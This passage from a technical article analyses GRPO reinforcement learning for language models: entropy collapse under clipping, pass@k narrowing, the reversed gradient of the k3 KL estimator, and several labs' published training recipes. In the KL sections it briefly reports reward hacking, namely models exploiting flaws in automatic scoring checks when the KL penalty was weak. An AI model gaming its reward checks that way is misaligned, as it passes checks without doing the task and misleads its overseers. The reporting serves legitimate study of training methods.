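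How much clipping matters depends on the number of updates per batch, which laboratories often leave out of their announcements. Two models trained with the same clipping limits could therefore have lost very different amounts of variety because of clipping.

### How far entropy falls, and what keeps it up

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four model families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without a KL term or any other measure to protect entropy. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94 and 93 percent.

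In *CE-GPPO*'s experiments with distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, entropy under plain GRPO ended near 0.06, the entropy of a 99-to-1 choice between two tokens. This figure is an average, and it probably combines many positions where one token is almost certain with a few where several tokens remain plausible.

The classic remedy in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, which adds the entropy times a small coefficient to the objective. The coefficient is hard to tune. The table compares the bonus with DAPO's higher limit.

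| Source | Change to GRPO | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CE-GPPO* | Bonus of 0.001 | Still ends near 0.06 | Lower |
| *CE-GPPO* | Bonus of 0.003 | Explodes | Much lower |
| *CE-GPPO* | Upper limit of 1.28 | Stays high, rises again from about step 300 | Higher |
| Cui and colleagues | Bonus of 0.0001 or 0.001 | Hardly changes | No clear gain |
| Cui and colleagues | Bonus of 0.005 | Stable | No better than other baselines |
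| Cui and colleagues | Bonus of 0.01 | Explodes | No clear gain |
| Cui and colleagues | Upper limit of 1.28 | Higher early on, later unstable | Slightly higher |

A coefficient of 0.003 was too high in one set of experiments, while 0.005 was about right in the other. The usable range is narrow, and it varies with the model and training setup. A laboratory that copied a published value could therefore end up with a model that has lost its variety or one that produces incoherent text.

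Raising the upper limit is more forgiving, but its benefits vary. For the 7-billion-parameter model in *CE-GPPO*, it improved accuracy from 55.3 to 59.7 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 40.3 to 48.7 percent on the 2025 AIME. Cui and colleagues found much smaller gains when they averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
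| GRPO with an upper limit of 1.28 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These runs made eight updates per batch, so the upper limit should have had many chances to take effect. Raising it still did less to keep entropy up than the two methods that target covariance directly, which fits the view that clipping is a secondary cause. But the researchers who ran the comparison also developed both of those methods. The KL term can also keep entropy up, since it ties the model to a reference model whose outputs are usually more varied.

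### Other algorithms lose entropy too

No part of this mechanism is unique to GRPO. The covariance argument applies to any policy gradient method, and GRPO took its clipping rule from PPO. In the Countdown study by Park, Kaur and Arora, PPO lost entropy faster than GRPO and had a lower pass@32. The comparison used a single random seed, so it does not establish that PPO is generally worse, but it is evidence against collapse being unique to GRPO.

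Entropy also collapses early under other algorithms that have no critic. Cui and colleagues saw this in all their experiments, which included GRPO, the related method REINFORCE++, and PRIME, which adds a learned reward for intermediate steps. They also plotted accuracy against entropy for Qwen2.5-7B under GRPO, PRIME and the leave-one-out method RLOO. The three curves coincided, so the algorithms got about the same accuracy at a given level of entropy. The plot doesn't show whether they lost entropy at the same speed, which would be more useful for finding a signature.

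GRPO's division by the standard deviation could speed up the loss of entropy, because it gives easy prompts more weight than they have under Dr. GRPO, and the covariance is largest on easy prompts. It cannot be the main cause, because Park, Kim and colleagues left it out of their runs and entropy still fell. A pair of runs that differed only in the division would show whether it contributes.

Some methods related to GRPO behave differently. *CE-GPPO* found that under CISPO, which keeps every token in the update but limits the weight of each, entropy fell rapidly late in training and accuracy dropped sharply. It also cites a report that GSPO can have the opposite problem, an entropy explosion. The details of the formula clearly matter, but an outsider could not tell from a released model's low entropy which formula had produced it. They also could not tell how much entropy the model had lost,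 because models differ widely in entropy before reinforcement learning begins.

### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Few users see a model's token probabilities, but anyone can sample many answers to each problem and count how many problems the model solves at least once. This measure, pass@k, is very sensitive to problems that the model solves only rarely.

Suppose a model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and a harder one 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 95 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy rises from 17.5 to 47.5 percent, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts falls from 98 to 50 percent. The trained model is therefore less useful to someone who can check many answers, although it is better for someone who wants only one.

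Yue and colleagues made this the test in an influential 2025 argument that RLVR narrows the range of solutions a model can find. If the starting model catches up when it gets enough attempts, training has only made it quicker at finding solutions that were already within its reach. Cui and colleagues give this view conditional support. In their runs without entropy protection, accuracy R followed the curve

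$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where a and b depend on the model and the data. Once entropy reaches zero, accuracy can go no higher than b − a. With a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps, they could predict the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. They blame this ceiling on the loss of entropy, though, and not on any inherent limit of reinforcement learning, and they warn that the curve may not hold for other models and training data.

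If they are right, keeping entropy high should raise the ceiling, and some evidence supports this. Park, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each of three clipping rules and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Clipping | pass@32 (%) | Average accuracy of single answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 53.5 | 38.0 |
| No upper limit | 58.5 | 38.2 |
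| No lower limit | 50.2 | 35.6 |

Removing the upper limit left single answers about as accurate as before but raised the share of problems the model solved in 32 attempts by five points. This is the best evidence that clipping itself, rather than the reward, makes a model lose some solutions. The gap is about twice the standard deviation between runs, so it is probably real, although there were only three runs. Removing the limit can also make training unstable. When Chen and colleagues trained a distilled Llama model on random rewards without clipping, its accuracy rose for 100 steps and then fell sharply at around step 150 as the gradients exploded.

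Results from longer training are similar. Luo and colleagues raised the weight of rare tokens in correct answers by 10 percent whenever entropy fell below a target of 0.3. Over 5,000 steps, pass@32 on AIME problems stayed above that of their GRPO baseline, whose accuracy had peaked at around step 1,000. Because this compares two trained models, it shows that GRPO missed solutions but doesn't show that either model surpassed the one it was trained from.

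Entropy is nevertheless a poor substitute for measuring pass@k directly. A model that always gave the same correct answer would have zero entropy and a perfect pass@k. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that ranking the methods by entropy matched neither their ranking by accuracy nor their ranking by pass@64. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still answered 71 percent of the MATH-500 problems correctly. Clip-Cov was designed to preserve entropy, but at the same model size its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent in 400 steps as its answers ran on to the length limit.

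Park, Kim and colleagues found a strong link between entropy and pass@32, but they varied only the clipping limits, on one model and one set of grade-school problems. The two findings are compatible. More entropy may well mean more solutions when everything else is fixed, but across different methods the entropy can come from useful alternatives or from noise.

The strongest recent evidence against a general narrowing comes from outside mathematics. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model with 27 billion parameters to turn informal descriptions of programs into formal specifications, and compared it before and after reinforcement learning on about 300 problems. The trained model solved more problems than the starting model at every number of attempts up to 256. It solved 88.2 percent within 8 attempts, while the starting model solved 85.7 percent within 256. The trained model solved 33 problems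 that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved.

This result is hard to explain as a mere shift of probability away from rare solutions, but it does not prove that the trained model found solutions the starting model could never have produced. The gap between the models shrank from 13.0 to 10.6 points between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. Both models also sampled with settings that exclude the least likely tokens, which may have hidden some of the starting model's rarest solutions.

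Other results suggest that narrowing can be avoided even where it is common. MaxRL usually raised pass@k above the starting model's on mathematics, where GRPO and RLOO had lowered it in smaller experiments, and the coding company Cursor reports that best-of-K scores rose during the training of its model Composer 2. *AuXSpec* also cites work from 2025 in which prolonged reinforcement learning added most where the starting model was weak. Differences in the starting model's ability may explain why the two sides disagree. Base models have seen a lot of competition mathematics and can already solve many of the problems occasionally, so training can add little to pass@k at large k and may reduce it. Training has more room to improve pass@k on a less familiar task, where the base model has fewer occasional successes to lose.

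## What the KL term does and what happens without it

Unlike the other suspect parts of GRPO's formula, the KL term is meant to limit how much training changes the model. A checker scores only the final answer, so the reward does not stop a model from forgetting other skills, drifting into strange language or exploiting flaws in the scoring. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) gives these risks as the usual reasons for penalizing divergence from the reference model. But GRPO's version of the penalty does not affect the model as its definition implies, which could leave its own artifact.

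### A correct value with the wrong gradient

At one position in an answer, the divergence that the penalty is supposed to limit is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

KL(π_θ‖π_ref) is the average log-ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the reference model's, over tokens drawn from the trained model. KL(π_ref‖π_θ) averages over the reference model's tokens instead and generally has a different value.

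Trainers usually estimate the divergence from the one token that the model sampled. If δ is the log-ratio for that token, the three common estimators are

$$k_1=\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\delta^2,\qquad k_3=\delta+\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}-1\Big)$$

The average of k1 is the divergence by definition, but k1 is noisy and often negative. GRPO uses k3, which adds to k1 a term that averages zero, so its average is also the divergence, but it is never negative and is usually less noisy. The average of k2 differs slightly from the divergence, and the difference is smaller when the two models are similar.

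GRPO puts this estimate in the loss, so the software differentiates it to update the model. The gradient of an average has two parts, one from the change in the estimate for each token and one from the change in how often the model samples each token. Automatic differentiation computes only the first. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that an estimator can therefore have the right value but still give the wrong gradient.

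| Estimator | Average value | Multiplier on ∇log π_θ(a) | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Correct | 1 | Zero |
| k2 | Biased | δ | Correct |
| k3 | Correct | 1 − π_ref(a)/π_θ(a) | That of KL(π_ref‖π_θ) |

With k1 in the loss, the gradient of every sampled token's log-probability gets the same multiplier, whether the model has raised or lowered that token's probability. These contributions cancel on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, so k1 in the loss does not penalize the model on average.

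For k3, averaging over the model's own samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}\Big)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\Big]=-\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The 1 contributes nothing, and in the other part π_θ(a) cancels. GRPO's penalty therefore follows the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction. (Tang and Munos call this direction the reverse KL, while Shah and colleagues call it the forward KL.)

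Tang and Munos describe this restraint as incidental. All of the pull towards the reference comes from the extra term in k3, whose purpose was to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves k3's average value correct but multiplies the pull by the same constant.

The error is easy to fix. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, passes on a recommendation to use k2 instead. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training library verl has an option that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. Two laboratories could therefore both report a KL penalty based on k3 and still train with different gradients.

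### What the reversed penalty does to two tokens

Suppose training has raised one token's probability from 0.05 to 0.5 and lowered another's from 0.5 to 0.05. For the first token, the correct multiplier is log 10, or 2.3, but k3 gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. For the second, the correct multiplier is −2.3, which pushes the token's probability back up, but k3 gives 1 − 10 = −9.

The model samples the second token a tenth as often as the first. Multiplying by these frequencies gives an average strength of 0.45 for both tokens under k3, but the correct values are 1.15 for the first and 0.12 for the second. GRPO's penalty is therefore too weak on tokens whose probability has risen and too strong on those whose probability has fallen sharply. This should help preserve rare alternatives, but the corrections are infrequent and large. A token that has fallen from 5 percent to 0.05 percent appears on average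 once in 2,000 draws, and then gets a multiplier of −99.

The objective scales all of these multipliers by β. On a token that has gained probability, k3's multiplier never exceeds 1, so with the β of 0.04 in DeepSeek's first experiment, the penalty pulls the token back with a weight of at most 0.04. By comparison, the only correct answer in a group of four has an advantage of 1.73. The penalty should therefore matter most where the reward contributes no gradient, as in silent groups.

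The reversed gradient also changes where training ends up. If a model maximizes the reward R minus β times the intended divergence, the best distribution over answers is proportional to π_ref exp(R/β). With the divergence reversed, Tang and Munos give the best distribution as

$$\pi(o)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(o)}{c-R(o)}$$

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model solves a prompt 10 percent of the time, rewards are 0 or 1, and β is 0.1. The intended penalty would allow a success rate of 99.96 percent, but the reversed one would hold it to 91.1 percent. These figures treat the whole answer as one choice and leave out the division by the standard deviation. In a small simulation without a language model, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with k3 converges to the second distribution.

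The gradient has another error when answers are many tokens long, which k2 would not fix. An unusual opening can lead the model into text to which the reference model assigns low probability throughout, but a KL term in the loss penalizes each token only for its own log-ratio. The correct gradient also penalizes the token for the later divergence it leads to. Yao and colleagues add this missing part in FRPO, which subtracts from GRPO's advantage β times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the answer.

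### Which estimator, and where to put it

When the penalty goes into the reward, as in PPO, the software treats the estimate as a fixed number, and the policy gradient includes the term that automatic differentiation misses. With k1, that term alone is the correct gradient.

Shah and colleagues tested both placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 MATH problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. They used RLOO and made every update on fresh samples.

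| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss, as in GRPO | Reversed divergence at each token | Stable |

With k1 in the loss and β at 0.05, Qwen performed about as well as with no penalty, as the derivation predicts. Its training became unstable at β = 1, and Llama's was unstable at every value tested except 0.1. The gradient of the k1 term averages zero but still adds noise, which increases with β.

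The two example tokens suggest why k3 in the reward is so destructive. The token that fell from 0.5 to 0.05 has a k3 value of 10 − 1 − 2.3 = 6.7. Deducting this from the reward makes the token still less likely, which raises its k3 value further, so the penalty drives the model away from the reference. With k1, the same token would get a bonus of 2.3.

Of the two stable choices, k1 in the reward gave better results. Shah and colleagues compared the trained models on two mathematics tests and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which they counted as outside the training domain. At β = 0.05, Qwen's accuracy with k1 in the reward was higher than with k3 in the loss by a relative 6.21 percent on mathematics and 19.06 percent on science. Llama's relative gains were 15.94 percent on mathematics and 3.65 percent on science.

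The researchers attribute the gain to the correct gradient. They also trained Qwen with each estimator in the reward and the loss at once, which gives the correct gradient for both estimators, and both versions beat k3 in the loss alone. But the same β may not restrain a model equally under the two penalties, and lower values of β generally gave better results, so part of the gain could come from weaker restraint. Comparing models at equal distance from the reference model, instead of at equal β, would separate the two explanations.

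GRPO's normalization complicates the choice of where to put the KL penalty. Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models with GRPO on about 12,000 mathematics problems, and training collapsed at every size when they put the penalty in the reward. They argue that the penalty then changes the mean and standard deviation that GRPO uses to rank the answers.

If all four answers in a group are correct and there is no penalty, their advantages are zero and the group produces no update. If the penalty for diverging from the reference lowers their rewards by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, GRPO scales these differences up to advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The group now produces a full-sized update based only on divergence. Lowering β would not help, because it cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, which probably explains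 why the same placement worked for Shah and colleagues.

The evidence is mixed on whether GRPO benefits from its usual KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of Yao and colleagues' models solved within 16 attempts, averaged over their six benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| GRPO without a KL term | 49.5 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
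| GRPO with KL in the loss | 50.9 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| FRPO | 52.2 | 66.6 | 72.6 |

The usual KL penalty improved all six scores for the 4-billion-parameter model and lowered all six for the largest. This difference is hard to attribute to size. With the penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 50.9 percent of the 2025 AIME problems and the 30-billion-parameter model only 22.0 percent, which suggests that results can vary a lot from one training run to another. The paper's margins of error come from resampling the answers, so they do not cover this variation.

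### How much the reference limits success

Mroueh works out where GRPO's success rate should settle if the penalty uses the exact divergence. He assumes that each round of training finds the best possible policy for the current advantages, without clipping. If the model had success rate p in the last round, the next rate is

$$h(p)=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)+\epsilon}}\Big)}$$

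where p_ref is the reference model's success rate on the same prompt and ϵ is a small stabilizing constant, unrelated to the clipping limit. In terms of log-odds, each round starts again from the reference model and adds 1/(βσ), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training settles when h(p) = p, and Mroueh proves that any such rate is above the reference's.

The final rate can depend heavily on the reference when β is large. With β = 1, repeating the formula gives:

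| Reference success rate | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 100% | 31% | 45% | 68% | 100% |

The first value is an oddity of the idealized calculation. When success is very rare, σ is tiny, so a single success gets an advantage of about 10, which is enough to bring the model to near-perfect accuracy in one round. In a real group of eight samples, a success can get an advantage of at most 2.65.

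At the values DeepSeek used, the final success rate hardly depends on the reference model's rate. Since σ is at most 0.5, a β of 0.04 adds at least 50 to the log-odds of success, which raises practically any nonzero starting rate to 100 percent. Replacing the exact divergence with k3's average gradient hardly changes this. If the whole answer counts as one choice, training then settles where √(p(1 − p)) = β(p − p_ref), and a reference rate of 10 percent leads to 99.9 percent. At these values, the penalty hardly limits how often a model can succeed, but it can still affect which correct answers the model gives.

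Mroueh also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with β = 0.1. Average success on the test problems rose from 21 to 37.5 percent. Success rates on some individual problems rose quickly to 100 percent, others oscillated, and problems that the reference never solved hardly improved. This matches the general behavior of the recursion, but at this β the recursion predicts that nearly every problem with a nonzero starting rate should end near 100 percent. The model's limited ability and the short training therefore probably explain the 37.5 percent average better than the KL term does.

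### Training without the term

The KL term's clearest benefit is that it keeps training stable when the data are out of date. Large training runs often generate answers and update the model in parallel, so the model learns from answers that an older version of it wrote. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 this way with Dr. GRPO on the number puzzle Countdown, using high levels of delay and a small β of 0.005. Training was unstable without the term, but adding it either as k1 in the reward or as k3 in the loss kept training stable. They saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. They also cite earlier work in which resetting the reference at regular intervals closed the performance gap between runs with and without the term.

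With fresh samples, the KL term can be unnecessary or even harmful. Shah and colleagues also trained the Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, and it did best without the term. In the MATH runs, increasing β lowered accuracy on both mathematics and science.

A stronger penalty made the science results worse, which is evidence against the idea that the penalty prevents forgetting of skills outside the training domain. This evidence is limited, because multiple-choice science questions require much of the same reasoning as mathematics and the runs lasted only 250 steps. A better test would measure skills that mathematics training is unlikely to improve, such as translation or knowledge of history, at several values of β, including zero.

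Shah and colleagues tracked two measures of drift in Qwen during training. The divergence KL(π_ref‖π_θ), the direction k3 penalizes, stayed lower with k3 in the loss, while entropy stayed lower with k1 in the reward. Both results fit the two-token example, where k3 does more to bring back abandoned alternatives. They caution that neither measure directly explains why k1 in the reward led to higher accuracy.

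There is less evidence about language mixing and style. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues measured them, so we cannot tell from their runs whether the KL term prevents either. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning even though its training included the term, at a very low β. Evidently a weak penalty does not always prevent language mixing, so mixing in a released model is not good evidence that its trainers dropped the term. Exploitation of the scoring is more clearly linked to the penalty. Mroueh cites 2024 work by Lambert and colleagues in which models exploited automatic checks of output constraints when the KL penalty was weak.

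### Each model stays close to its own reference

With either direction of the KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by a factor that depends only on the reward. This affects how alike models are, because two correct answers to a prompt have the same reward and so keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference.

Suppose one laboratory's reference model gives four algebraic solutions for every geometric one, and another's gives them in the opposite ratio. If both methods always give the right answer, the KL term would preserve these opposite preferences even if the laboratories trained on the same problems with the same version of GRPO. The term should therefore tend to keep different laboratories' models different, unless their reference models were already alike.

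This is an inference from the idealized optimum. Neither Shah and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues compared how alike models are when trained from different references. Real training stops well before the optimum, and a small β ties the model only weakly to its reference. Resetting the reference, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, weakens the tie further, because the penalty then limits how far the model moves between resets instead of its total distance from the starting model.

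Dropping the term would not necessarily make the models more alike either. Without it, every mixture of the two correct methods earns the same reward, and the outcome depends on the starting model and chance. Since GRPO can lose variety during training, the first model might end up using only algebra and the second only geometry, making them less alike than before. Researchers could test this by training several starting models on the same problems, with and without the KL term, and measuring how similar their correct solutions are before and after training.

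## Which versions of GRPO the laboratories run

Two models can share an artifact of GRPO only if both laboratories trained with the term that causes it. Several laboratories publish enough of their training formulas to compare them. They differ in all four places where artifacts can enter, and none of the formulas below is the original from *DeepSeekMath*.

### Composer 2 drops two of the suspect terms

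Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. The company started from Kimi K2.5, an open 1.04-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, continued its pretraining on code, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy gradient method in which the model attempts each task several times, and explains how the method differs from GRPO.

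For Composer 2, Cursor followed Dr. GRPO in removing the division by response length, which causes a length bias. It also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because this would magnify small differences in reward when every attempt in a group is equally correct. Such differences remain because the model also earns reward for good coding style and communication, and loses some for poor tool calls.

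One of the small differences is length. Cursor subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here x is a weighted sum of the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. The penalty for one more unit of effort is (1 + kx)^(−q), which shrinks as x grows. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, going from 3 units to 8 adds 2 points to the penalty, while going from 99 to 104 adds about 0.5. The model therefore learns to be quick on easy tasks without losing much reward for long work on hard ones. Because Cursor rewards brevity directly, the length of Composer 2's answers is weak evidence about the averaging rule.

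Cursor kept a KL term but replaced GRPO's estimator, k3, with k1, because the variance of k3 grows very fast as two distributions move apart. Its report illustrates this with two normal distributions of unit variance, for which k1 has a variance of 2d and k3 has a variance of e^(2d) − 1 − 2d, where d is the true KL divergence.

| True divergence | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of k1 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
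| Variance of k3 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 50 | 22,000 |

k3 is a steadier estimator than k1 until the divergence between the models passes about 0.6, after which k1 is steadier. Cursor's argument therefore holds for a model that has moved far from its reference.

The argument concerns only the value of the estimate, though. The main text of the report does not state whether the KL term goes into the reward or the loss, which matters more than the variance because k1 restrains a model on average only when it is in the reward. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Composer 2's penalty restrained the model at all.

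Cursor reports that both the average score and the best-of-K score, the best result among K attempts, rose on held-out tasks throughout reinforcement learning. Its researchers interpret this as a sign that training widened the range of problems the model could solve, rather than only making it more likely to produce solutions it already favored. The result shows that a large production run can improve single answers without worsening the best result from repeated attempts. However, Cursor reports no matching run that kept the two terms, so the result does not establish that dropping them was responsible.

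During training, Composer 2 also picked up unwanted habits, such as leaving long chains of thought in code comments or using no tools except the terminal. Cursor watches for such behavior and adds rewards to correct it. A laboratory that does this will remove many quirks before release, whatever caused them.

### DeepSeek has changed its own formula

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a GRPO objective over whole answers, with division by the standard deviation and k3 in the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives an objective that works token by token and divides by each answer's length, but its advantage is the reward minus the group mean, with no division by the standard deviation. DeepSeek, which invented GRPO, introduces this version as a review of the method and does not comment on the omission.

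DeepSeek made only one of the two changes that Dr. GRPO recommends. V3.2 should have no difficulty bias from the standard deviation, but it could still have the length bias.

DeepSeek also repaired the KL term. It multiplies k3 by r, the same probability ratio that clipping limits, and the software then differentiates both factors. With δ again standing for the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference's, the multiplier on the gradient of the token's log-probability becomes

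$$r\,k_3+r\Big(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\Big)=r\,\delta$$

because k3 equals δ + π_ref/π_θ − 1. On the first update r is 1, so the multiplier is δ, which is the correct value and the same as for k2. A token that has fallen from 5 percent to 0.05 percent now gets −4.6 instead of −99. DeepSeek gives these huge multipliers as its reason for the change, since they make updates noisy and can destabilize training. The repair still leaves out each token's effect on divergence later in the answer.

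The strength of the KL penalty varies by domain. DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better in some domains, including mathematics, so one model may be trained with more than one value of β.

V3.2 also has a rule that is not in the original formula. It excludes a wrong answer from the update if the average log-probability of the answer's tokens has dropped too far since sampling, but it always keeps correct answers. This works somewhat like a lower clipping limit for whole answers, and should slow the disappearance of answers that are already becoming less likely.

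The rewards for V3.2 include a length penalty and a bonus for keeping to one language. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, only on reasoning data and with a weaker length penalty. The length of V3.2's answers and its consistency of language are therefore partly results of the rewards DeepSeek chose.

### GLM-5 uses two versions in one model

Zhipu AI, another Chinese laboratory, trained GLM-5 in several stages with different formulas. For reasoning problems, the objective in *GLM-5* (2026) divides by each answer's length and by the standard deviation, and it uses DAPO's clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.28. Zhipu dropped the KL term to speed up improvement.

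The clipping limits may have had no effect. Zhipu describes this stage as entirely on-policy, with 32 answers per prompt. If that means a single update per batch, clipping never acts. A separate filter still discards any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the generation software and the training software.

Zhipu also chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, solved rarely or never, but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve. This selection probably had more effect on which problems influenced training than dividing by the standard deviation did. The large groups help with such problems. At a success rate of 5 percent, about 19 percent of groups of 32 contain no correct answer and so give no training signal, compared with 66 percent of groups of eight.

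For coding and search agents, GLM-5's second formula subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation or anything else. Someone who found a trace of standard-deviation normalization in GLM-5's mathematics might therefore find none in its work as an agent. The trainer also ignores any token whose probability has risen or fallen beyond set limits since sampling.

Practical limits can also decide such choices. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics, reports that the trainers left out GRPO's KL term because the model in training and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of two H100 processors. They also omitted the division by the standard deviation and excluded answers cut off at the length limit from the update. Cursor tried excluding such answers at small scale but stopped after seeing no benefit.

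### GSPO and CISPO came from training very large models

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which a router picks a few of many subnetworks, called experts, to process each token. After an update, the router may send the same token through different experts, so the token's probability, and with it GRPO's ratio for that token, can jump for reasons that have little to do with learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that both GSPO and CISPO came from organizations that were applying reinforcement learning to large models of this type.

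GSPO smooths out these jumps by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios in an answer. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 5 and all the others have a ratio of 1, the ratio for the answer is 5^(1/1000), or about 1.0016. GRPO would clip that token if the answer was correct, but under GSPO it has almost no effect. The drawback, which *HISPO* (2026) points out, is that GSPO gives every token in a long chain of reasoning the same correction.

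GSPO keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation and reintroduces a division by length in its ratio. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, links GSPO to Alibaba's latest Qwen3 models. It links the vision model Qwen3-VL to SAPO, another algorithm from the same team. SAPO treats positive and negative advantages differently, and it weakens the update gradually where GSPO cuts it off. Knowing that Qwen trained a model therefore doesn't identify the formula used either.

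Other groups use GSPO with their own settings. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) used it to train coding agents without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Each round had 128 attempts and two updates, so clipping could affect only the second update.

MiniMax, a Chinese company, introduced CISPO in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). If a token in a correct answer has doubled in probability since sampling, its ratio is 2. With an upper limit of 1.2, GRPO drops the token from the update, while CISPO lowers its weight to the limit and keeps reinforcing it. Rare tokens hit the upper limit most often, so CISPO should help them more than GRPO does.

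MiniMax compared CISPO, its own algorithm, with DAPO and GRPO by training Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics problems. CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on the 2024 AIME in half as many steps, and beat both DAPO and GRPO when given equal steps. In *CE-GPPO*'s experiments, however, entropy under CISPO fell sharply late in training.

MiniMax was still using CISPO for its M2.5 model in February 2026, according to the company's *Forge* (2026). The formula for the M2 series has moved further from GRPO. It averages over all the tokens in a group and has no lower limit on a token's weight. The advantage is the reward still to come after each step minus a baseline for that attempt, without dividing by the group's standard deviation. MiniMax also rewards speed and penalizes mixing languages.

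### The recipes side by side

The table shows what each laboratory has published. "None shown" means that the published formula has no such term, though the laboratory may still have used one in the full training run.

| Model | Laboratory and date | Length averaging | Division by standard deviation | Clipping | KL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | No division by length | Yes | Symmetric, on whole answers | k3 in the loss |
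| Qwen3 (GSPO) | Alibaba, 2025 | By each answer's length, through the ratio | Yes | On whole answers | None shown |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, December 2025 | By each answer's length | No | Symmetric, on tokens | Corrected k3 in the loss, weak or absent in some domains |
| GLM-5, reasoning | Zhipu AI, February 2026 | By each answer's length | Yes | 0.8 and 1.28 | Removed |
| GLM-5, agents | Zhipu AI, February 2026 | Not stated | No | Drops tokens outside the limits | None shown |
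| MiniMax-M2.5 (CISPO) | MiniMax, February 2026 | By the group's total tokens | No | Caps each token's weight from above | None shown |
| Composer 2 | Cursor, March 2026 | Removed | No | Not stated | k1, placement not stated |
| DeepSeek-V4 specialists | DeepSeek, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Five recipes from December 2025 onwards specify whether to divide by the standard deviation, and four of them don't. Laboratories have changed their treatment of length less. DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5's reasoning stage and GSPO all still divide by each answer's length in some way, although the length bias was the best known of the suspected biases. If recent models share any of GRPO's artifacts, it is more likely to be the length bias than the difficulty bias.

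OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish these choices for their main models, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the three uses GRPO. The table is biased towards laboratories that release their models openly.

### DeepSeek-V4 copies its specialists into one model

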